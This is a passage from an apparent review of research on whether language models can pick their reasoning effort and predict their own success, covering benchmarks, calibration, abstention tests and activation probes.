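For gpt-oss-20B, the simplest explanation is that the model reasoned moderately on every problem. HRBench doesn't report which effort level was set when the model received the self-selection prompt. If it was medium, the model may just have used medium effort throughout. This would fit the size of the gain, since self-selection achieved 71 percent of the accuracy gain between the model's lowest-compute setting and full thinking. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), fixed medium effort achieves 64 percent of the gain from low to high effort on AIME 2025 and 63 percent on GPQA. HRBench lists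 fixed low, medium and high effort among its baselines but gives no results for them on this model, so it lacks the comparison between self-selection and fixed medium effort that would settle the question.

Seed-OSS-36B could have done something similar by using a moderate budget on most questions. The appendix omits the prompts for Kimi-K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, though it says it includes every prompt. Kimi-K2.5's score of 80.8 percent is well above its score in either mode alone, which could reflect good choices of mode, better prompt wording or fewer unfinished responses.

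Models in these comparisons also reason in no-thinking mode, so the choice in HRBench is often between reasoning in the thinking block and reasoning somewhat less in the reply. Qwen3.5-9B wrote 12,800 tokens per AIME problem with thinking off. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) found the same behavior in an earlier model, Qwen3-8B, which averaged 4,062 tokens on AIME 2024 problems in no-thinking mode and 11,394 in thinking mode.

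### When the model judges first

The judge-then-solve results are better evidence about choosing, because the model never sees the difficulty instruction while it solves the problem. The solving call adds only a one-sentence instruction to be a helpful assistant and solve the problem carefully.

With that change, the method's lead over the coin toss mostly shrinks or disappears. It falls from 6.1 points to 2.9 on Qwen3.5-9B and from 7.3 to 4.3 on Kimi-K2.5. On gpt-oss-20B and Seed-OSS-36B, the method is about half a point below the coin toss. Thinking helped these two models most, by 12 and 24 points on average, so they had the most to gain from reasoning on the right questions. The judge also had a middle option, which should have raised the result above a random mixture of the two extremes even if it chose poorly.

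Kimi's result is the best sign of real selection in HRBench. With a nearly plain prompt, it scored 3.9 points higher than with constant thinking and used 17 percent fewer tokens. The lead might still come from a handful of AIME problems, since each one is worth 0.7 points in the average, or from limited budgets that helped responses finish. The same explanations could account for the smaller leads on the other models. On Qwen3.5-9B, most of the lead came from the programming sets, where the method scored 6 to 8 points higher than constant thinking with 94 to 95 percent of the tokens. A thinking budget on some problems could explain that gain, which a few well-chosen direct answers could hardly produce.

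On GPQA, the judge sent 93 percent of questions to thinking mode, and accuracy was 52.0 percent, below both fixed modes. Ning and colleagues attribute this to the model's inability to answer the questions in either mode. But the same model scored 69.7 percent with Sketch-of-Thought, so it could answer many of those questions.

Sun and colleagues ran a similar test on newer and stronger models in October 2026. Their prompt describes the task and the available effort levels, warns that more thinking takes time and money and "on an easy task buys nothing", and asks for the lowest level that will solve the task. This gives the model a clearer threshold than the words "simple" and "complex". The model chooses a level in a separate call at low effort, then works on the task at that level.

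Seven models, including Claude Sonnet 5, Kimi K3 and three versions of GPT-5.6, were tested on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out on a command line. Letting the models choose their reasoning level in advance had no consistent advantage over assigning levels at random. On 44 software-engineering tasks, Kimi K3 solved 79.5 percent with either method, but cost 3.1 percent less when it chose the level.

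Choosing how much to reason is hard on agent tasks, because the instructions may reveal little about what will go wrong and more effort doesn't reliably help. When GPT-5.6-sol went from its second-highest to its highest tested level, it solved five new tasks but failed eight that it had solved before. Each task ran only once per level, so many of these changes are probably luck, which no judge could have predicted. The lowest setting also isn't always the cheapest. On tasks that GPT-5.6-luna solved at every level, it averaged 21.5 calls with reasoning off and 5.4 at low effort, and running with reasoning off cost 4.6 times as much.

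Raising effort after a failure worked better than trying to predict failure. Sun and colleagues started each task at the lowest effort and retried at the highest only if an external check rejected the result. With GPT-5.6-sol on Terminal-Bench, this had a success rate of 88.6 percent, compared with 83.0 percent when always using the highest effort, and cost 17 percent less. Part of the gain comes from having a second attempt, and the method needs a reliable checker, so it requires much more than a prompt.

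### What training added

Ning and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-9B on mathematics problems in three ways, keeping the same prompts:

- **Supervised fine-tuning:** the model learns to imitate its own shortest correct response to each problem.
- **Preference training (DPO):** the model learns to favour that response over longer correct ones and over wrong ones.
- **Reinforcement learning (GRPO):** the model tries each problem eight times. A wrong answer earns nothing. A correct one earns 1 point plus up to 0.5 for brevity, so a correct response half as long as the full-thinking one earns 1.25.

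The training data for judge-then-solve were the modes that solved the problems with the least compute, not the responses. The reinforcement-learning version trained only the judge and kept the model that solved the problems fixed.

| Training | Self-selection: accuracy (tokens, thousands) | Judge-then-solve: accuracy (tokens, thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.6 (12.4) | 44.1 (14.3) |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 47.8 (10.4) | 44.5 (9.9) |
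| Preference training | 48.3 (9.7) | 44.8 (8.0) |
| Reinforcement learning | 47.9 (8.5) | 44.6 (5.0) |

Reinforcement learning raised accuracy by less than a point in every case, but it cut token use by a further 31 percent with self-selection and 65 percent with judge-then-solve. Although the training problems were all mathematics, the reductions carried over to science and programming.

The researchers conclude that training mainly teaches the model when to skip unnecessary reasoning. For self-selection, a simpler explanation fits the figures at least as well: the model learned to write less everywhere. Reinforcement learning cut tokens by 27 to 37 percent on every benchmark, including AIME, and the reward favors shorter output whether the model skips its thinking or shortens it.

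In judge-then-solve, the trained judge probably relied on limited budgets. On AIME, the fixed model averaged 12,800 tokens in no-thinking mode and 23,100 in thinking mode, but only 7,100 with the trained judge. Choosing between the two full modes would be unlikely to bring the average that low.

The AIME results need replication because the scores did not change at all with training. For self-selection, the score was 24 of 30 before training and after each of the three kinds of training, although token use fell by up to 27 percent. For judge-then-solve, it was 22 of 30 all four times, although token use fell by up to 68 percent. This could be chance, but scores on 30 problems usually move by one or two when a model's weights or settings change.

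### Why the results differ from 2025

Model size doesn't explain the difference, because Qwen3.5-9B falls within the range of the distilled models of 2025, which had 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Its training is a more likely explanation. If Qwen3.5 learned its two modes in the same way as Qwen3, it has often left its thinking block empty. Doing so was unfamiliar to the distilled models and Qwen-2.5-VL. But Qwen3.5 has no official text command for switching modes, so the prompt still depends on the model's general ability to follow instructions.

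The new prompts are also better written. They specify what to do with the thinking block at each level of difficulty, and they allow brief reasoning as a compromise. The 2025 prompts mostly offered a vaguer choice, and two of them told the model to reason step by step. HRBench tests no older models and doesn't try the older wording on the new ones, so it can't separate the effect of better prompts from that of better training.

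In most of the 2025 tests, full reasoning was clearly more accurate than NoThinking, so a prompt that skipped reasoning on questions that needed it lost points. On Qwen3.5-9B under HRBench's limits, however, full thinking was less accurate on average than no thinking, and skipping it at random would have raised the score. Under those conditions, a prompt can look successful even if the model skips reasoning about as often on hard problems as on easy ones, as it did in AutoThink's tests.

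## Can a model say how hard a question will be for it?

The experiments described so far rarely show whether a model misjudged a question or judged it well and then chose badly. To test judgment more directly, researchers leave out the choice of mode. They ask a model how likely it is to succeed, or how much effort a question will take, and compare its ratings with its results. The ratings usually predict failure better than chance, but often only slightly. They work best on factual recall and less well on mathematics, where a chain of thought often helps most.

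### Calibration and discrimination

Ratings are well calibrated if they match the model's success rate, so that the model gets 80 percent of the questions right where it states an 80 percent chance. They discriminate well if they are higher for questions the model gets right than for questions it gets wrong. Suppose a model rates four questions before answering them:

| Question | Stated chance of success | Result |
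|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | Right |
| B | 90% | Wrong |
| C | 85% | Right |
| D | 80% | Wrong |

The average rating is 87.5 percent and the model gets half the questions right, so it is overconfident by 37.5 points. AUROC measures discrimination by comparing each question the model got right with each one it got wrong. A has a higher rating than B and D, and C has a higher rating than D but a lower one than B. Three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Subtracting 37.5 points from every rating would remove the overconfidence and leave the AUROC unchanged. If the model rated all four questions at 50 percent, it would be perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC would be 0.5, no better than chance.

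With a judge-then-solve prompt, overconfidence is fairly easy to fix by raising the threshold for skipping reasoning. If the script skips reasoning whenever the rating is above 0.8, it skips on A, B and C. Raising the threshold to 0.92 limits skipping to A. But no threshold lets the script skip reasoning on C and not on B, because the model wrongly rated B above C. A self-selection prompt has no numeric threshold to raise, so overconfidence does harm as well as wrong ordering.

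To see what an AUROC means in practice, suppose a model fails half of its questions, its ratings for successes and failures follow two bell curves of equal width, and a script sends the lower-rated half of the questions to thinking mode. That half would contain 54 percent of the failures with an AUROC of 0.56, 62 percent with 0.67, and 72 percent with 0.80. A random half would contain 50 percent.

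None of the studies below compared difficulty ratings with how much reasoning improved the models' answers. A model can correctly expect to get a question wrong and still gain little from reasoning about it.

### Before and after answering

A model that rates a question's difficulty after answering can use its answer and any working, but by then it is too late to choose whether to reason on the first attempt.

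It is hard to get a reasoning model to predict whether it will solve a problem before it tries, because it can solve the whole problem in its hidden chain of thought and then report the result as a prediction. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, had to set the reasoning budget to zero to prevent this when they asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks. The prompt asked for only a percentage and warned that failing after predicting success would have very serious consequences.

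Every model overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at distinguishing questions they would get right from those they would get wrong. Newer and larger Llama and GPT models were no better at this than older and smaller ones. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and better at making the distinction.

Predictions did not reliably improve as models got further into a task, though the researchers had expected them to. On 499 software-repair tasks, ten models gave a new rating after each tool call. Only four models' final ratings, given after the work was finished, were significantly better than their first ratings at separating the tasks they solved from the tasks they failed. The Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked, because their confidence also gradually rose on tasks they would fail. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

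### Asking about effort instead of confidence

Confidence may not be the best thing to ask a model about. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models answer questions from 38 tasks and then rate themselves from 1 to 10 on seven scales. Four scales concerned competence: the effort the model had put in, its understanding of the problem, its ability to solve it, and its confidence in the answer. The other three, about pleasantness, self-esteem and goals, predicted little.

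The best single rating had a higher AUROC than confidence by 6.7 to 10.1 points on average, depending on the type of model and the difficulty of the tasks. These figures somewhat overstate the advantage, because they use whichever of the seven ratings worked best for each model. The seven include confidence, so the gain can never be negative. Comparing confidence with the effort rating on every task is a stricter test. The researchers sorted the tasks in five ways, which produced 17 overlapping categories. The table gives AUROC for some of them.

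| Kind of task | Confidence | Effort | Best rating for that kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 0.825 | 0.683 | 0.856 (ability) |
| Procedural knowledge | 0.681 | 0.769 | 0.769 (effort) |
| Slow, deliberate reasoning | 0.638 | 0.722 | 0.722 (effort) |
| Mathematical reasoning | 0.592 | 0.624 | 0.624 (effort) |
| Causal reasoning | 0.587 | 0.540 | 0.600 (understanding) |
| Average of all 17 | 0.664 | 0.682 | 0.710 |

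Effort did better than confidence in 13 of the 17 categories, but its average lead was only 0.018. Choosing the rating to suit the task helped more. The weak result on mathematical reasoning is a problem for a model that has to decide when to reason. The model can predict quite well whether it will recall a fact, but a chain of thought may not help with recall. It predicts much less well whether it will solve a mathematics problem.

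Confidence was also far too high on the harder tasks. With ratings rescaled from 0 to 1, it exceeded accuracy by 20 percentage points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 34 for Gemini 3.0 Flash and 53 for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Effort, with its scale reversed, was within 9 points of accuracy for all three. That closeness is partly due to scaling, since an effort rating of 7 out of 10 isn't a probability. A more useful difference is that effort ratings spread over the whole scale, so fewer questions tie.

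### Declining to answer

Bhattacharyya and colleagues also tested ratings made before the answer. They gave six models hard questions and let them abstain. In the baseline condition, the prompt only mentioned that the model could abstain. In others, the model rated its expected effort, ability or confidence, or all three, before answering or abstaining.

The researchers scored abstention with F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low if either is low. Precision is the share of abstentions that fell on questions the model would have got wrong, and recall is the share of such questions on which it abstained.

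| Model | Accuracy when it must answer (%) | F1, option only | F1, after rating effort | Accuracy on answered questions, after rating effort (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 28.2 | 0.323 | 0.594 | 39.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.2 | 0.424 | 0.546 | 46.9 |
| GPT 5.2 mini | 38.5 | 0.387 | 0.425 | 45.7 |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 27.7 | 0.156 | 0.186 | 29.4 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 52.4 | 0.037 | 0.070 | 53.0 |
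| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.6 | 0.126 | 0.060 | 27.0 |

Claude's gain is the largest, but a model that fails most questions can raise its F1 by abstaining more often. Claude's F1 would have been 0.84 if it had abstained on every question. The published rates for each benchmark imply that Claude abstained on about 15 percent of questions when it only had the option and about 33 percent after rating its effort. Rating its effort made Claude abstain more often, but its precision stayed at roughly 95 percent.

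About two thirds of the extra abstentions came from the mathematics questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test on which Claude got 4.1 percent right. After rating effort, it abstained on 67 percent of them and got 3.1 percent of the rest right. It seems to have recognized that these questions as a group were too hard for it, without being able to tell which few it could solve. It chose much better on a set of factual questions, abstaining on 61 percent and getting 50.3 percent of the rest right, compared with 21.7 percent when it had to answer everything.

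Gemini abstained on 0.2 percent of the factual questions, although its ratings of expected effort partly predicted its accuracy. When the researchers ranked its questions from least to most expected effort and averaged its accuracy over every possible cut-off, the result was 0.719, compared with about 0.52 for a random order. Part of that difference could come from telling easy benchmarks from hard ones. Even so, Gemini had a usable signal and hardly acted on it, which is a different failure from misjudging difficulty.

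The prompt also didn't stop a model from working on the question before rating it, so some of these advance ratings may have come after a hidden attempt to answer.

### Weaker results on exam questions

Difficulty ratings did much worse in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* by Li, Chen and colleagues (2025). They had 21 models rate questions from a US medical licensing exam, an English reading test and the two parts of the SAT, a US college admission test. They checked whether each model rated the questions it got wrong as harder. The average AUROC was 0.56. GPT-5 had the highest average, 0.67, and several small models were at chance.

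However, the prompt asked the models how difficult each question was for students and gave them the correct answer, so the study is a poor test of whether models can predict their own success. It is a better test of prompts that mention "difficulty" without saying for whom, such as the HRBench prompt, which tells the model to act as a problem difficulty classifier. A model could reasonably interpret "difficulty" there as difficulty for people.

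*The Self-Execution Benchmark* (Ezra, Weizman and Azaria, 2025) tested how well models judge which questions will be hard for them. Each model ranked 1,000 MMLU questions, in groups of four, from easiest to hardest. The rankings were compared with an order that put questions the model answered correctly before those it got wrong, then sorted each set by the number of tokens used. Large models put about 70 percent of pairs in the right order and small ones about 60 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

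The prompt again supplied the answers, which removes some of the uncertainty a model would normally face. The ranking also depends heavily on answer length. The larger models got 80 to 88 percent of the questions right on average, so in roughly 70 to 80 percent of pairs the model was right on both questions or wrong on both, and token count alone decided the order. The result is mainly evidence that models can roughly predict how long their answers will be, which choosing a mode well also requires.

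### Surface features and human difficulty

Models may rate difficulty poorly because they judge how hard a question looks, or how hard people would find it, which often differs from how hard it is for the model. Li and colleagues found that, of the third of medical exam questions that students found hardest, 70.4 percent were solved by over 90 percent of the models. The rank correlation between difficulty for models and difficulty for students was 0.13 on that exam and 0.39 on SAT mathematics, where 1 would mean that both rankings were the same.

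*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) tested whether models can still predict their own errors without such cues. In its Delegate Game, a model sees a question and either answers it or passes it to a teammate whose record it has seen. The goal is for the team to get as many questions right as possible, so the model should hand over the ones it is likely to get wrong. The model never has to state its confidence, so the test doesn't reward plausible-sounding self-descriptions.

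Ackerman then measured how well the decisions followed the model's earlier results on the same questions, after controlling for surface cues such as topic, answer type, question length and the share of characters that aren't letters, along with human difficulty ratings where available. The partial correlation did not exceed 0.3 for any of 17 models on any of four question sets. The cues often predicted the decisions at least as well as the earlier results did. In nearly 30 percent of the cases where a cue significantly predicted delegation, the model tended to delegate the kind of question it was better at. For example, several models delegated questions with numeric answers more often, although they did better than average on them.

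Effort ratings also depend heavily on general difficulty. Bhattacharyya and colleagues measured how much each rating improved a statistical prediction of success. When the prediction already accounted for prompt and response length, adding effort improved its fit by 0.083 on the hard tasks, on a scale where 1 is a perfect fit. When it instead accounted for difficulty ratings from outside sources, adding effort improved the fit by only 0.006. For confidence, the improvement fell from 0.067 to 0.010. On these figures, the outside ratings already contained most of the predictive information in a model's effort ratings, although the researchers describe the model's ratings as largely keeping their predictive value.

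The 12 models also agreed closely on which tasks took the most effort. On the hard tasks, their agreement was 0.81 for effort and 0.58 for confidence, where 1 means identical rankings. Agreement this close on effort leaves limited room for the ratings to reflect differences between models, though different models may well struggle with the same tasks.

### Does judging a question require solving it?

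Ezra and colleagues point to a more basic obstacle, which is that a language model can't run itself on a question and inspect the result before it replies. It therefore has to estimate how hard the question will be. By contrast, a universal Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can take its own description as input and run it.

A model can sometimes estimate difficulty well without attempting the problem. For example, multiplying two ten-digit numbers will obviously take longer than multiplying 7 by 8. But for the AIME problem about number bases, whether a model goes wrong may depend on a step that appears only when solving it. A reliable judgment then requires most of the solution, which uses the tokens that skipping the reasoning would have saved.

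The gap between facts and mathematics fits this account. A model may be able to tell from reading a factual question whether it can easily recall the answer, but it has to work out the answer to a mathematics problem. Needing to solve the question first can't be the only obstacle, though, because extra work didn't reliably improve the ratings. In the Self-Execution Benchmark, reasoning models could think before ranking the questions, but they averaged 68.3 percent, compared with 68.7 percent for comparable models without reasoning. In the software tasks of Barkan and colleagues, most models predicted no better at the end, when they had done nearly all the work, than at the start.

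Models can also anticipate their own answers to some extent. In Ackerman's Second Chance Game, a model was told that its earlier answer was wrong, without being shown that answer, and asked for a different one. To comply, it had to work out what it would have answered. GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini changed their answers more often than they did after a neutral request to choose again, and neither random guessing nor deliberately picking implausible options explained the difference. The best models still changed their answers only about half as often as they should have.

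### Overconfidence and missing feedback

Another possible reason is that a model normally has no record of its own past failures. Its training text describes what people and older systems find hard, and a new conversation doesn't include the model's results from earlier ones.

Barkan and colleagues supplied such a record by offering models nine programming contracts in a row. For each contract it accepted, a model gained $1 if its code was correct and lost $1 if it was incorrect, and then saw the outcome. Half of the tasks were within the model's abilities, so accepting or declining all of them had an expected profit of zero. The researchers asked models about success without a chain of thought, which is close to the probability p₀ in the decision rule for reasoning.

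By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had learned to accept only about half the time, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as often as before and made almost nothing. Sonnet profited by becoming more cautious, but even it didn't get better at telling which tasks it could solve. After eight contracts, every model still predicted on average that it would succeed more than half the time.

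Each model's decisions to accept or decline closely followed its own stated probabilities, so the problem here was poor estimates. In the abstention test, by contrast, Gemini had informative estimates but didn't use them.

Eight outcomes may be too few to learn from, but the test was also easy in one way, because the researchers used only tasks that their original models had either all solved or all failed. A model could have sorted these by general difficulty without knowing anything about its own particular abilities. Feedback of this kind would probably make a model choose to reason more often without helping it pick the questions that need it.

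### Signs of self-monitoring

Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that larger models reported less effort on the same tasks. The rank correlation between reported effort and model size was −0.45 on the standard tasks and −0.25 on the hard ones. Surface cues such as wording can't alone explain these differences between models, because the questions were identical. The researchers suggest that effort ratings partly reflect what each model can do.

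That is possible, but self-esteem ratings had an even stronger negative correlation with model size (−0.54 and −0.47), and they hardly predicted failure. Larger models may simply use the rating scales differently. A model can also report less effort on every question without its ratings predicting which ones it will fail.

Ackerman's results are better evidence, because they concern differences between questions for the same model. Many models delegated more on questions they had got wrong, even after Ackerman controlled for the surface cues. The link was stronger when Ackerman used entropy, a measure of how widely the model had spread its probability over the answer options, instead of correctness. The partial correlation reached nearly 0.5 for the best model. Models don't have direct access to these probabilities, so the result suggests that an internal signal of uncertainty affects both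 the probabilities and the decision to delegate.

Whether a model answers correctly is also a noisy measure of what it knows. On questions the models chose to answer in the game, nearly 30 percent of their answers differed from the ones they had given earlier. This inconsistency would weaken the correlation even if the models monitored themselves well. But Ackerman can't rule out cues that the controls missed. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a review of this research, leaves open whether models monitor themselves or reproduce memorized patterns.

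Newer models generally did better in the Delegate Game, and current models may do better still, since the most recent one tested dates from August 2025. But few of the tested models gained much from what they knew about themselves. A team that delegates well should get more questions right than either player would alone. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5's team did, by 5.4 points on GPQA and 8.6 points on a set of short factual questions. In most other cases, the team would have scored higher if its stronger player had answered every question.

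## Does a model hold information about difficulty that it does not report?

A model may rate difficulty badly because it has no useful information about its chance of success, or because that information never reaches its written answer. Researchers try to tell these apart by reading the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token. In the most direct comparison, activations predicted the model's failures far better than its answers about difficulty did. But the program that reads the activations must first learn from hundreds or thousands of questions with known outcomes, which a prompted model doesn't have.

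### How a linear probe works

A linear probe is a simple formula that predicts something about a question, such as whether the model will get it right, from the model's activations. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained probes on mathematics and programming questions in four steps:

1. Have the model answer each question several times, and record its success rate or whether its most common answer is right.
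2. Give the model each question again, but stop it before it writes anything. Save the activations, at every layer, for the last few tokens of the prompt.
3. Pick one layer and one token. Each question now has a list of numbers h, and a standard fitting procedure finds the weights w for which the weighted sum w·h best predicts the recorded results.
4. Repeat this for every layer and token, keep the combination that does best on held-out questions, and test it once on new questions.

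When the result is either right or wrong, the probe turns the sum into a probability. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) writes this as p = σ(w·h + b), where b is a constant and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. In practice, h has over a thousand numbers. If h had only two, with weights of 1 and −2 and b = 0, a question with activations 3 and 1 would get a sum of (1 × 3) + (−2 × 1) = 1. The predicted chance of success would then be 73 percent.

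If the probe does well on new questions, the model's activations before it starts answering contain information that predicts whether it will succeed. A weighted sum can't solve a mathematics problem, so the model must have computed the information the probe uses, though that could be just the question's topic.

Even when a linear readout of a model's activations scores well, the model may not use the information. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), a readout at the token just before the answer explained about 20 percent of the variance in confidence, but changing the activations there didn't affect the confidence the model later stated. A readout just after the answer explained about 75 percent, and changing those activations did affect the stated confidence. A model that must choose its mode before answering has only the earlier, weaker signal.

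### Predicting a model's own success

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues compared their probes with two formulas trained on the same results. One was based only on which words a question contained, and the other only on the question's length. The table gives AUROC averaged over three sets of mathematics problems.

| Model and measure of success | Linear probe | Words | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, single answer | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
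| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, single answer | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, single answer | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| gpt-oss-20b, low effort, majority of five | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium effort, majority of five | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| gpt-oss-20b, high effort, majority of five | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.46 |

The probe did best in every row except the third, where length did better. On the programming problems of LiveCodeBench, the formula using words alone scored close to the probe, with 0.86 against the probe's 0.91 for a 3-billion-parameter coding model and 0.83 against 0.81 for the distilled 7B reasoning model.

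For gpt-oss-20b, the probe got worse as effort increased. Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that longer reasoning makes success harder to predict. Much of the drop comes from AIME 2025, which counts for a third of the average. At high effort the model failed only 2 of the 30 problems, so the probe's score of 0.375 there depends on 56 pairs of a failed and a solved problem. On MATH, the probe did as well at high effort (0.86) as at low effort (0.85). But on 2,975 problems from the AMC contests, which aren't in the average, its score fell from 0.79 to 0.69, so higher effort probably does make the probe worse on some kinds of problem.

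### Difficulty for people and difficulty for the model

An earlier study, *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (Lugoloobi and Russell, 2025), trained probes on 60 open models to predict difficulty ratings instead of success. For ratings based on human performance, the best rank correlation between predicted and actual ratings was 0.88 on AMC problems and 0.81 on Codeforces programming problems. It was only 0.58 on GSM8K, where the ratings came from the results of other language models.

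The researchers conclude that models represent how hard a problem is for humans much better than how hard it is for language models. However, the two kinds of difficulty ratings cover different problems, and the GSM8K ratings don't measure difficulty for the model whose activations the probe reads.

The 2026 study fixed both problems by using the same AMC questions throughout and each model's own success rate. Correlations were 0.83 to 0.87 for human difficulty and 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's own. Some of the remaining gap may be noise, since the researchers estimated gpt-oss's success rates from only five answers per question. But they used 50 answers per question for the Qwen models, which still reached only 0.64. Despite the lower correlations, probes trained on a model's own results predicted its failures better than the human ratings did.

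If models rate difficulty from the stronger signal, that would help explain why their ratings often reflect difficulty for people. Similarly, gpt-oss-20b wrote longer reasoning on problems that people find hard, even when it could solve them reliably.

Lugoloobi and Russell also tested whether the signal for human difficulty affects what a model does. While Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved MATH-500 problems, they shifted its activations along the direction given by a probe's weights. Shifting toward "easy" shortened the responses and raised accuracy at every difficulty level, while shifting toward "hard" lengthened them and mostly lowered accuracy.

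The direction affects the output, but the model may not use it as a judgment of difficulty. In the main example, the unmodified model repeated one word until it ran out of tokens. Pushing the model toward "easy" made it write code and reach the right answer, but a push in an unrelated direction might also have stopped the repetition.

Lugoloobi and Russell then trained the same model on mathematics with reinforcement learning, which raised its MATH-500 score from 64.7 percent to a peak of 76.2, and trained new probes after every step. The probes predicted human difficulty about as well as before, or better. They predicted the GSM8K ratings less well, with correlations falling by up to half in the early and middle layers. Lugoloobi and Russell suggest that training overwrites a noisy signal. Since the GSM8K ratings describe other models, the result doesn't show that this model lost information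 about which problems it finds difficult. The result also comes from a single training run on a small model.

### Asking the model and reading its activations

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Already Knows*, compared two ways of judging difficulty on the same models and questions. They asked two vision-language models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, "Is this question difficult for you?" and allowed only "Yes" or "No". They also trained a two-layer neural network to predict success from each model's activations. A question counted as easy if the model answered it correctly in all three attempts, and as hard otherwise.

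Their network learns from whole responses. At each token before the last, training moves its prediction toward the one it makes at the next token. At the last token, training moves the prediction toward a score for the finished answer. The prediction at any point therefore estimates that score, apart from a discount factor. To rate a new question, the network uses only the activations from before the first answer token. The table gives AUROC.

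| Test set | Qwen, asked | Qwen, activations | InternVL, asked | InternVL, activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench (images) | 0.52 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| ScienceQA (images and text) | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.92 |
| MathVista (images) | 0.51 | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| CommonsenseQA (text) | 0.45 | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.83 |
| StrategyQA (text) | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| GSM8K (text) | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.68 |

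A yes-or-no answer can only sort questions into two groups, which puts the prompt at a disadvantage in AUROC. But the network still does better when its output is also limited to yes or no. On MMBench, Qwen called nearly every question easy when prompted, so it correctly identified 90 percent of the easy questions but only 6 percent of the hard ones. The network correctly identified 91 percent of the easy questions and 79 percent of the hard ones.

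The network's best scores may be largely due to the variety of the questions. MMBench and ScienceQA mix many topics and tasks, so a network can do well by learning which kinds of question the model usually gets wrong. Zhu and colleagues don't compare the network with a formula based on words or length. On GSM8K, where all the questions are short arithmetic word problems, the network scored 0.67 for Qwen, about the same as checking whether ten sampled answers agreed (0.66).

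*Predictive Scheduling for Efficient Inference-Time Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Brown, Muppidi and Shahout, 2026) also compared a prompted judge with a trained one. The distilled 1.5B Qwen model attempted each GSM8K question 100 times with at most 256 tokens of reasoning. The 20% of questions with the lowest success rates counted as hard, the 20% with the highest as easy, and the rest as medium.

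OpenAI's o4-mini-high, prompted with one example of each category, chose the right category for 41.6 percent of the test questions. A copy of the 1.5B model fine-tuned on the labels was right on 66.3 percent. Answering "medium" every time would have been right on 58.7 percent, since 760 of the 1,294 questions were medium.

The prompt made a hard task harder by telling the judge that 60 percent of questions were medium, but also to choose "hard" whenever a case could be made for it. The judge also had to predict the failures of a different, much weaker model. The prompt's example of a hard question asks how far someone runs in a week by doing three 60-meter sprints three times. Few people would find that hard, and a judge would struggle to guess that the small model often fails it.

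The trained judge in that comparison read the question's text rather than using a probe on fixed activations. The researchers trained a small network on activations for a separate task, predicting the success rate at 16 token limits. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.74 with the true rates, compared with 0.44 for a fine-tuned copy of the model. The researchers didn't test prompting on that task.

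### Do probes lead to better choices?

A probe that predicts failure well can still save little, as DiffAdapt's probe did compared with its oracle. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues trained a separate probe for each of five options: two 7B models, and gpt-oss-20b at low, medium and high effort. For each question, a router picks the option with the highest p − λc, where p is the predicted chance of success, c is the option's average cost and λ is the weight on cost. This is the decision rule for reasoning, using estimates in place of the true probabilities.

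On MATH, gpt-oss-20b at high effort solved 92.0 percent of the problems for $40.00. The router solved 92.1 percent for $12.56, a saving of about 70 percent that the paper highlights. But gpt-oss-20b solved 91.4 percent for $11.78 with medium effort on every problem, so most of that saving does not require choosing an option for each problem. The probes added about 0.7 points over medium effort. An oracle that knew which options would succeed solved 95.7 percent for $6.44. On GSM8K, the router did almost no better than always using the 7B mathematics model.

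Along with the prompted methods, Tan and colleagues tested a small network that takes the model's activations at the end of the fake thought as input. By the random-mixture formula, the network beat a coin toss by 3.9 points on both the 1.5B and 7B distilled models, while the confidence prompt beat it only on the 1.5B model. As with that prompt, nearly all of the network's lead comes from one or two AIME problems. Without AIME, the lead falls to 0.8 points on the 1.5B model and 0.2 on the 7B model.

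The best results come from *Self-Route* (He, Ding and colleagues, 2025). The system asks the model for a very brief plan, then applies a linear probe to the activations at the plan's last token. If the probe predicts that a short answer will be right, the system uses one; otherwise it uses full reasoning. With Qwen3-8B, this cut average token use by 54 percent and lowered accuracy by about 2 points.

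MATH-500 is the fairest test of these choices because it is large enough and reasoning helps there. By the same formula, Self-Route beat a coin toss by 3.8 points when choosing between two 32B models, by 2.2 points with Qwen3-8B, and by only 0.2 points when choosing between Qwen2.5-7B and the distilled 7B model. These figures slightly favor the method because the published token counts seem to leave out the plan. On GSM8K, for example, the 32B system used only 4 more tokens than the short-answer model alone, while the 7B model's plans averaged 67 tokens.

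Writing a plan also lets the model start on the problem, so Self-Route's results don't show what a model could report from the question alone. He and colleagues didn't test whether the model, after writing the plan, could say which mode it needed.

### An unreported signal, or a lesson from the labels?

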